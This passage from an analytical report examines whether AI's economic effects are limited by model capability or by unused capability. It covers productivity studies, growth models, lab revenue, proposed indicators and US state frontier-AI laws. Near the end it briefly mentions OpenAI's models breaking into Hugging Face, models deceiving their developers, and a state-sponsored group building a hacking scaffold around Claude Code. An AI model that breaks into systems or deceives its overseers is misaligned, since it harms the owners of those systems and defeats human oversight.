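The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. A bank with 30-year-old systems would probably gain less than this company did, especially since the company set no limits on developers' AI spending. He et al. treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

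Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Human review fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, and reviews with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though this measure would not reveal code that works but will be hard to maintain in three years.

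This company eased its bottleneck by letting the models it already had review code as well as write it. Whether this was a good use of unused potential depends on the number of defects, which nobody has counted yet. AI-written code doesn't have to get less human review, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably caused most of it.

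Pull requests are a middle stage in making software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked later stages too, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It covered three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated activity of developers who had adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

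| Stage of work | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code probably exaggerate the early gain, because AI can write long code where a person would write something short. But the gain keeps shrinking after that stage, from 180% for commits to 30% for releases. The doubling that He and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a much smaller increase in finished products.

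Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. They found no difference in trends before adoption, and ran the same test on tools without AI as a check. But adopters chose when to start. The data also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, which might include some of the most valuable work.

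The researchers explain the pattern with a formula for how much of a gain survives the next stage. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

[wA^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where w is how much the next stage depends on the earlier one, and σ is how easily extra output from one can replace human effort in the other. A σ below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If w is 0.5, multiplying the first stage by 2.8 raises the second by 24%. Multiplying it by infinity would raise the second by only 26%. A model that just wrote more code would add almost nothing, but one that reduced the need for review could add much more. Developers could also spend less time writing and more time reviewing, which the formula does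 not allow for.

New software benefits no one until people use it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps overall since mid-2025 but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found the good ones yet. The data don't show which explanation is right, and only the second suggests that better distribution would add much value.

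### From one firm to the whole economy

Economists call the same problem on a larger scale "weak links." If production needs many different tasks, the scarcest ones limit total output. In an example from Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of the American economy on this idea, with σ at 0.3. With that value in the formula above, if AI supplied unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for 30% of the value of output, total output would rise by only about 17%, before the people who used to do those tasks moved to other work.

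In the model, growth comes mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Automation also helps people produce ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up over time.

How fast growth accelerates depends greatly on how quickly machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern for business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes a real economy once income is infinite,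 but the result shows that automating every task has a different effect from automating nearly all of them.

Neither projection is a firm forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate in the other. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when each industry had automated particular tasks. They call this method "heroic" and describe the paper as preliminary.

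### Slow growth or an explosion

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that growth from AI will be slow. Much of the economy is in sectors that change slowly, such as government, health care and education. As AI makes other things cheaper, these sectors take up a larger share of spending and hold back overall growth more. Human obstacles also matter more as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still have to approve them and patients would still have to take part in trials. Cowen guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. After 30 years, that would make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise be, though few people would notice the difference in any one year.

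The opposing case assumes AI that can do research as well as produce goods. Its output would pay for more computers and robots, which would produce more goods and ideas and pay for still more machines. A shortage of workers would no longer slow growth, because people could manufacture more of the machines that do the work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of such explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%, if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. They accept that regulation, physical limits or problems controlling the AI could prevent it.

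Critics of the weak-link models think the models project automation too late. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, predicts that AI will automate tasks earlier than Jones assumes and that growth will therefore reach at least 30% a year by 2040. This is mainly a disagreement about capability. Cowen's argument depends less on capability, because patients and regulators would remain slow even if AI could do every laboratory task. Better simulations might reduce the need for some trials, but regulators would have to accept the simulations first.

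Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these disagreements in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with very accurate records, and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only about 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts.

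Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under it was 3.5%. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Both figures are far below the rates in the explosive scenarios, even though respondents were assuming AI abilities that would remove most of today's technical limits.

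Economists explained their forecasts by pointing to slow adoption, human bottlenecks, ageing populations, and shortages of energy and chips. Some noted that earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. But people had to operate those technologies, so they are weaker precedents for the scenario, in which machines could do nearly all the operating themselves.

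Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they differed on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how quickly AI would improve. Better tests of models would therefore settle only part of the argument. The economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7% a year, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. An economy doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth and in about ten at 7%.

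## Indicators that would tell the two scenarios apart

A useful indicator has to differ between a sector limited by what models can do and one with a large overhang of unused capability. Low use of AI fits both cases. A hospital that hardly uses AI may have found the models too unreliable for its work, or it may not have tried them yet. Surveys in which few firms report higher profits from AI have the same problem.

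Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the revision. Write O for a large overhang, L for limited capability and E for the evidence. If O and L are the only possibilities, then

P(O|E) = P(O) × P(E|O) ÷ [P(O) × P(E|O) + P(L) × P(E|L)]

Suppose a health ministry starts out thinking that O and L are equally likely. It then learns that hospitals' use of a certain model grew all year, although the model stayed the same. The ministry thinks this result had a 0.6 chance of happening if there is a large overhang, and 0.3 if capability is the limit. Its probability for an overhang rises to

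0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%

If it had learned only that use was low, the probability would have stayed at 50%, because it expects low use with a probability of 0.9 in both scenarios. A second result as strong as the first would raise the probability to 80%, provided the two results are independent, unlike two newspaper articles about the same investor call.

Unreliable evidence should change the ministry's estimate less. If the ministry thinks there is an even chance that the hospital figures are worthless, and worthless figures would show growth with a probability of 0.45 in either scenario, the likelihood of seeing growth becomes 0.525 with an overhang and 0.375 without one. The probability of an overhang then rises to only 58%. Most public figures on AI use come from unnamed sources or from companies that sell AI, so this smaller revision is often appropriate.

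### Does use of an unchanged model keep growing?

If a model has a large overhang of unused capability, people go on finding uses for it, connecting it to their data and getting permission to use it long after its release. Use should therefore keep growing for years even if the model never changes. If capability is the limit, people soon find the tasks the model can handle, and use levels off until a better model is released.

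ChatGPT users made more use of reasoning once GPT-5 selected it automatically. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who could already use reasoning models before the change, it rose from 7% to 24%. Altman gave these figures within days of the launch, so users' jobs and employers can't have changed much.

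But GPT-5 was also a new model, so better answers may explain some of the growth. Automatic selection raises the count whether or not the extra reasoning helps the user.

OpenAI's sales in autumn 2026 look more like levelling off. GPT-6 Astra remained its strongest released model from early September until 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue, the current pace of sales projected over 12 months, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Sales for the quarter were running nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. Part of the shortfall may be sales that OpenAI had expected from the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

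Use can grow while revenue stays flat, though. In October, OpenAI released a model for high-volume office tasks at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A customer who switched to it could do more work and pay less. Some customers may also have moved to other providers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in the month after 30 September, so demand for AI as a whole had not stopped growing.

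Changes in the use of a single model are hard to interpret because developers replace their models every few months. When users move to the successor, use of the old model falls even if people are giving AI more work overall. Researchers could instead follow organisations that keep one version for a long time, perhaps because they had to validate it, or measure the use of a single open-weight model. They would need to count tasks per worker, since the number of users can grow while each gives the model less work.

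### Does use jump when a better model arrives in an unchanged firm?

If capability is the limit, a better model should raise use within weeks, even where a firm's staff, data and rules don't change. Use should hardly move if the firm's own obstacles are the limit, because its lawyers still have to approve the new model and the model still can't access its databases.

Data from OpenRouter, a service that offers developers hundreds of models, gives some idea of how customers respond. Aubakirova (2025), in *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect*, groups users by the month they first used a model and tracks how many kept using it. Almost 35% of the developers who started using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later (the underlying study gives about 40%). Most of those who started in September or October soon left. Claude 4 Sonnet shows a similar pattern, with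 roughly 40% of those who started in May 2025 remaining after four months. Two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, never attracted a loyal group.

Aubakirova's explanation is that many developers have a valuable task that no model can yet do well. They try each new model on it, and when one works, they build their product around that model and keep using it. These developers would be strictly limited by capability, because they have the data, software and motivation and lack only a capable enough model.

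The retention curves fit this explanation but don't establish it. People who try a model in its first weeks may have more serious projects than those who come later. Later users also had less time to build anything before switching to the next model. Anyone who leaves OpenRouter to buy directly from Google or Anthropic looks like a lost customer in the data. Aubakirova infers that a model solved a new task from its users staying, without independent evidence of what the task was. She also works for an investment firm, which has an interest in finding loyal customers.

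The same curves also provide some evidence for an overhang. Developers on OpenRouter can switch to a newer model with very little effort, so those who stay with a five-month-old one apparently don't need more capability for that task, at least not enough to justify retesting their product. A new model may therefore remove a capability limit on the day it arrives, after which its usefulness depends on what people build with it.

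### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Revenue covers many more customers than OpenRouter does, but the figures vary in quality. Anthropic's come from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said publicly that its annualised revenue grew by 70% during the quarter (*Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman*, Exame, 2026).

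OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September is less certain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says OpenAI told investors in September that it was about $50 billion. The lower figure fits the other reports better. If annualised revenue rose by 70% to reach $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, which is equivalent to $10 billion in three months. The same growth rate ending at $70 billion would imply nearly $14 billion for the quarter.

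The cause of the growth is harder to identify. Brockman credited GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a customer's files and applications for longer tasks. OpenAI announced both on 9 July, so a firm that spent more in August may have wanted the better model or the better product. OpenAI also cut prices and strengthened its sales team.

Brockman said annualised revenue from businesses doubled during the quarter. But the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay rose only slightly, to 8.5%, according to PYMNTS, which cites a press report on OpenAI's investor presentation. Better models did little to persuade people to start paying for ChatGPT, which fits Evans's suspicion that many of them have little they want it to do. Businesses may have been waiting for better models, or for a product like ChatGPT Work.

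The release of GPT-6 Astra has a known date, which makes it easier to test for a capability limit, but revenue estimates from around that date are inconclusive. TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 13.4% in the four weeks from 27 August, which include Astra's release on 3 September, and by only 1.9% in nearly eight weeks from 2 October. If capability were the limit, one would expect revenue to jump after a release and then level off, as it seems to here. But growth of 70% over a 13-week quarter is about 18% every four weeks, so on these figures OpenAI grew more slowly around the release than in the quarter as a whole. TickerTrends sells such estimates, and its post doesn't explain why its series also rises by 9% in the eight days between the two periods.

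Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of this to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about quality, customers notice which model is best and respond within months. But they may not be giving AI more work in total, because a firm that moves its coding from Claude to Astra shifts revenue from one company to the other.

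There was probably little net switching of this kind between the two companies in the third quarter. Anthropic took about 63% of their combined revenue in both the second quarter and the third. The companies count some sales through cloud partners differently, but this affects the share more than the change in it. Prices also affect revenue. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same use, its revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

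One of Anthropic's figures follows the same customers over time, which makes it more useful for telling the two scenarios apart. Net revenue retention usually means a group of customers' current spending as a percentage of what they spent a year earlier. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September. If that applies to all of its revenue, customers who were already buying a year earlier account for about 75% of third-quarter sales.

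Most of the growth therefore came from existing customers spending more. Over that year they got several better models and also had time to train staff and connect data, so both scenarios predict the increase. The total also depends heavily on a few large buyers. Sacra, a data site for investors, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of them resell Claude inside their own products, their spending reflects adoption by thousands of other firms.

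Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That would be true in either scenario, because a company needs a better model than its rivals have to win customers, even if those customers use only a fraction of what the model can do.

A developer could run a much better test by giving a random half of its business customers a new model one month early, at the same price and in the same product. A new model may be easier to use without being much more capable, so it would help to compare expert users with beginners. If both groups use the new model more, capability was probably holding them back. If only the beginners do, the old model could already do the work, but only with skilful instructions.

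### Do new firms get far more from the same model?

New firms can organise their work around AI from the first day because they have no old software, job descriptions or approval rules to change. If these are the main obstacle, new firms should gain far more from a given model than established rivals do. If the model's own limits matter more, the gains should be about the same.

A study of one software company by He and colleagues comes close to this comparison. Developers at the company used the same AI tools but gained much more in recent code repositories than in older ones. This favours the overhang explanation, but not decisively, because old code may be harder for a model to understand. That would be a limit of the model, and a more capable one might handle the old code as it stands.

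OpenAI reports that its average employee uses 15 times as much reasoning in ChatGPT as the median Plus subscriber, and more than five times as much per message. OpenAI is a young company whose staff know the models well, but these figures are limited evidence of what other firms could achieve because they measure how much reasoning the staff used, not what they got out of it. Some of the staff also test ChatGPT as part of their job. And because the comparison is between an average and a median, a few extremely heavy users at OpenAI could account for much of the gap.

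Start-ups are a biased sample because their founders choose work that models do well, and those who choose badly go out of business and drop out of the comparison. A fair study would follow every new firm in a trade from its founding, including those that fail. In accountancy, for example, researchers could compare the cost of a correct tax return at new and established firms that use the same model.

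### Do old models match new ones when given today's scaffolds?

If progress came mainly from better elicitation, last year's model should do about as well as this year's when both have the same tools, memory and computing budget. If progress came mainly from greater capability, the older model should still do worse.

This test needs scores for both models in both scaffolds. Write M₀ and M₁ for the old and new models, e₀ and e₁ for the old and new scaffolds, and s for the score. The share of the total gain that was available without a new model is

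[s(M₀, e₁) − s(M₀, e₀)] ÷ [s(M₁, e₁) − s(M₀, e₀)]

If the old model scores 30 in the old scaffold and 45 in the new one, and the new model scores 60 in the new scaffold, the new scaffold accounts for 15 of the 30 points gained, or half. But if the new model scores 55 in the old scaffold, the new scaffold adds only 5 points to it, or a sixth of the total gain. Both answers are correct, because a better model may gain less from the new scaffold.

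On hard tasks, the evidence so far suggests that the limit is what models can do rather than how they are used. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol still seemed to be well behind Astra even with a better scaffold.

Such comparisons can underestimate old models, because programmers design scaffolds around the strengths of current ones. They can also overstate how useful old models are, because few customers could afford one that matches a new model's ability but costs 50 times as much to run. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how much retraining they will allow, because training last year's model to reason counts as drawing out unused ability by one definition and as making a better model by another.

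### Do abandoned projects fail through model errors or organisation?

Firms in a capability-limited sector would probably give up on AI projects mostly because the model made too many mistakes, whereas in a sector where much of what models can do is going unused, they would probably give up mostly because nobody would grant access to the data, approve the contract or change the way people work.

The evidence so far is anecdotal. The finance chiefs Sarah Friar met at Davos mostly blamed conditions in their own firms, while Epoch AI's staff found that the models themselves fell short. Both accounts may well be right about the organizations they describe.

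Asking managers why their AI projects failed wouldn't be enough to tell the two scenarios apart. A manager may prefer to blame the model, while the vendor blames the customer's data. Many failures have both causes. An insurer's records may be too messy for an agent, for example, even though an experienced clerk copes with them every day.

Model errors also look rarer than they are because some projects stop before the model does any real work. Suppose 60 out of 100 projects stop at the legal or security review. The other 40 reach real work, and 30 of them fail because the model makes too many mistakes. Two thirds of the 90 abandoned projects then failed for organisational reasons. But if every project had passed its review and the same error rate applied, 75 of the 100 would still have failed. A government that looked only at the recorded reasons might spend heavily on speeding up reviews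 and raise the number of working projects only from 10 to 25.

Firms could get better evidence by keeping the inputs from an abandoned project and rerunning them with each new model. If a later model succeeds with the same data and permissions, the earlier failure was probably due to limited capability. If every model fails because the legal department has withheld a document the task requires, limited capability did not cause the failure.

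### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

In a January 2026 report, OpenAI tried to measure the overhang more directly by comparing a power user, at the 95th percentile of Plus subscribers, with the median subscriber. The power user uses seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message, so power users also seem to send more than twice as many messages.

The ratio compares users only with one another, so it would still be seven if every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, even if they were all making much better use of ChatGPT. It would fall if the heaviest users canceled their subscriptions, although nobody else would have gained anything.

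Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of value. OpenAI's software now helps decide how long to reason, so a change in its settings could raise the token count without any change in what people do. A more efficient model would use fewer tokens, which would look like a fall in use. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that heavier use of reasoning doesn't show that anyone has become more productive. OpenAI's report treats it as a problem that 19% of active users of ChatGPT's corporate version have never used its data analysis feature, but heise online points out that some of them may have no data to analyse.

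OpenAI's comparison of countries has similar weaknesses. Among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries use three times as much reasoning per person as the lowest-ranked, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. These figures cover only Plus subscribers, and OpenAI acknowledges that in poorer countries, where $20 a month is a larger share of income, subscribers may be more intensive users than the average resident. OpenAI also can't see how much people use other companies' models.

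Osborne (2026) nevertheless writes in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that these differences already produce "real productivity gains". His main evidence is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But workers often misjudge how much time AI saves them, and those whose jobs suit AI best would both use more features and save more time. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments, and his article promotes that programme as a remedy. OpenAI's interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the company's figures wrong.

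A randomised trial would come closer to measuring the overhang. A firm could give half of its typical users the training, data connections and time that its power users have, then compare the quality and quantity of the two halves' finished work. If the half with the extra support caught up with the power users, the gap between them was unused potential. If it didn't, the power users probably had more suitable work to begin with.

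### Anthropic's possible and observed work

Anthropic's measure compares use with an estimate of what models can do. In a 2026 report on the labour market, Anthropic combined its usage data with ratings of job tasks that other researchers published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. By these ratings, AI could help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematical jobs, where the observed figure was 33%, and with 90% in office and administrative jobs.

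The apparent overhang, a 61-point gap, depends heavily on how the raters judged what was "possible". Their ratings could be too low for some tasks because they were judging language models as of early 2023, and today's can do much more. The ratings could be too high for other tasks because models may not reliably do in a real office what the raters judged possible.

Anthropic found that 97% of the tasks it observed people doing with Claude fall into categories that the raters considered possible. This supports the ratings, because it means people rarely use Claude for tasks that the raters thought impossible. But it doesn't show that Claude would do well at the "possible" tasks that nobody uses it for.

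The observed figure covers only Claude, so a task that everyone does with ChatGPT counts as done without AI. Anthropic also gives full weight to tasks that Claude automates and half weight to those where it assists a person. A score of 33% could therefore mean that Claude automates a third of the work or helps with two thirds of it. If staff used Claude as an assistant for every task, their occupation would score only 50%.

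Anthropic names both model limits and slow diffusion as possible reasons for the gap. One of its examples is authorising repeat prescriptions, which the raters thought a language model could speed up. Anthropic agrees but has not seen anyone use Claude for it. The law may forbid this use, pharmacies' software may not allow it, or doctors may think the time saved isn't worth the occasional wrong dose. Of these reasons, only the last would be a limit of the model.

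Like OpenAI, Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI could do much more work than it does now, since investors can interpret the gap as future sales. Independent testers could check by giving current models a random sample of the "possible" tasks that AI is not yet used for. If the models did half of them well enough for an employer to accept, about half of the gap would be overhang.

### The readings so far

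| Indicator | If capability is the limit | If there is a large overhang | Reading so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an unchanged model | Levels off within months | Keeps growing for years | Mixed: use of reasoning rose sharply once ChatGPT selected it automatically, but OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months |
| Use when a better model reaches an unchanged firm | Jumps within weeks | Hardly moves | Weakly favours capability for developers; unclear for other firms |
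| Gains of new firms and old firms from the same model | About equal | Much larger in new firms | Weakly favours overhang, from one company's code |
| Old models in today's scaffolds | Stay behind new ones | Catch up | Favours capability on hard tasks |
| Reasons for abandoning projects | Mostly model errors | Mostly data, approval and management | Anecdotes on both sides |

Better data would do more than better theory to tell the two scenarios apart. No developer publishes how much work the same customers give its models before and after a release, with changes in price separated from changes in use. Anthropic's filings give revenue and customer numbers, but not this comparison. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that several figures were still blank after an amendment in November. OpenAI, which has put off its listing until 2027, discloses less.

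There is also no public register of abandoned AI projects that records how far each one got and what the model did wrong, and no regular series of tests of old models in new scaffolds. No statistical office compares the output of new and established firms that use the same model. Usage data would be the easiest to obtain, because developers that charge by the token already have to record how much each customer used each model.

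## What each scenario implies for regulation, and how to time the rules

Lawmakers have to write rules before anyone knows how large the overhang is. Every rule applies when some event occurs, such as a model's release or a patient's injury, and the events that matter most differ between the two scenarios.

### Where law can act

The law can apply to AI at four stages. During training, a government can require developers to report large projects and to protect the model's weights from theft. At release, it can require safety tests, published results or even a licence. Once a hospital or bank uses the model, rules for that sector can require accuracy, human checks and good records, whichever model the product contains. After an AI system has harmed someone, courts can award damages and regulators can impose fines.

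Early rules can prevent harm that later rules can only compensate for, but regulators know less when they write them. Testers can't list everything people will do with a general model. A court knows what happened in the case before it, but damages would be little help after an engineered pandemic. Early rules are also easier to enforce, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while millions of firms might use them.

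If AI is capability-limited, most changes in its benefits and dangers come from new models, so a regulator can catch most of the important ones by testing each model at release. If there is a large overhang of unused capability, people can do more with the same model every month, as someone builds a better scaffold or thousands of firms connect the model to their payment systems. These changes happen without a new release for the regulator to examine.

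Suppose that what a skilled user can get out of an unchanged model doubles every d months. If the regulator tests it every T months, then just before the next test the latest result is too low by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If better use doubles what a released model can do every 12 months, the result of a single test at release will be too low by a factor of four after two years. Quarterly test results would never be too low by more than about 19%. The 12-month doubling time is hypothetical, and if capability is the limit, the actual doubling time would be so long that one test would be enough.

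### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call such improvements "non-model gains". These gains can come from longer reasoning, better scaffolds and access to restricted assets such as classified data. In future, they might also come from robots, models that keep learning after release, or large numbers of AI systems interacting. Because developers cannot foresee all of these gains, pre-release tests will miss some dangerous abilities.

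Two of their examples come from hacking. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Outside groups have built similar systems. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code.

Extra computing power can also make restrictions on the best models less effective, by letting people do the same work with a weaker model. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

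Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the underlying model limits what any scaffold can do. Most of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, and on hard tasks a better scaffold has rarely made up for a weaker model. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can cause serious harm, even if the most dangerous abilities stay at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for fraud, where the damage grows with the number of criminals, but less so for a weapon that requires an ability no released model has, since more people trying would not supply that ability.

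### Remedies and their costs

Some of the remedies Goemans and colleagues propose would keep the duty on developers. Developers could watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, then retest their released models with them. The computing power for retesting would cost little compared with training a model. For example, Epoch AI's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems cost a little over $220,000. Developers could also forecast how much a model will gain after release. Forecasting is most promising for inference compute, where gains follow fairly regular curves, and least promising for restricted assets, which outsiders cannot examine.

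Other remedies would extend duties to more companies. For example, regulators could require a firm that builds an unusually capable agent on someone else's model to test that agent. Such firms would be hard to find among the many whose products add nothing dangerous.

Cloud providers could verify their customers' identities, scan some customer activity for misuse, or investigate sudden increases in computing use. Much of this conflicts with privacy law and with the providers' own contracts. Heavy computing use may also stop being a useful warning sign, because a bank checking its own code for flaws could look much like a criminal checking the same code.

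Regulators could also oversee developers as organisations, by requiring them to register and maintain safety departments with real authority. But licences tend to protect established companies, internal procedures can become a formality, and neither does much about open-weight models. For agents, governments could require limits on access, and identity codes that let investigators trace their actions.

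Goemans and colleagues accept that some of these obstacles may be impossible to overcome, and they mostly ask for research instead of immediate legislation. Their employer, Google, might benefit from rules that share responsibility with other companies, but those rules would also burden its large cloud business.

### What the American state laws would catch

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws on frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The laws put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They come close to a national standard because the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, by lawmakers' estimate (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

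The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) counts the compute used for original training and for any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer adds later. It therefore covers some of the gains after initial training, but ignores inference compute and scaffolds. If a model is trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and extra training that uses 1% as much compute brings a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold of 10^26. Its legal total is only 4.04 × 10^25, about 40% of the threshold.

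A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. A new scaffold around an unchanged model may not qualify.

Other parts of the law work better if there is an overhang. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including models they have not released. They must normally send the state a summary every three months, even when they have trained nothing new. From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year.

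The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

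Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase such a risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, with no reported injuries. Developers would probably have to report a similar breach only if the models had deceived them outside a test designed to elicit deception. Regulators might therefore never hear about many events that reveal what existing models can do.

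New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires no audits. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, that the registration portal is already open, and that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Large developers will have to send summaries of internal risks within 30 days of each quarter's end. New York is also building some ability to test models itself. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, over five times the yearly budget of the federal testing centre.

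The fines are small for companies this size. Both New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. Bad publicity, or having its false statements used in later lawsuits, may deter a company more.

A firm does not take on these duties merely by buying AI from someone else. An insurer whose AI agent wrongly refuses claims would have to answer for it under insurance, consumer or discrimination law. If most of the coming change is in how firms use existing models, much of it will fall outside the scope of the frontier laws.

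The states' authority is also uncertain. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 presidential order for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois prepared for possible federal rules by letting developers comply with a federal standard instead of its own, if the state judges the federal standard at least as strict.

### Europe's two sets of rules

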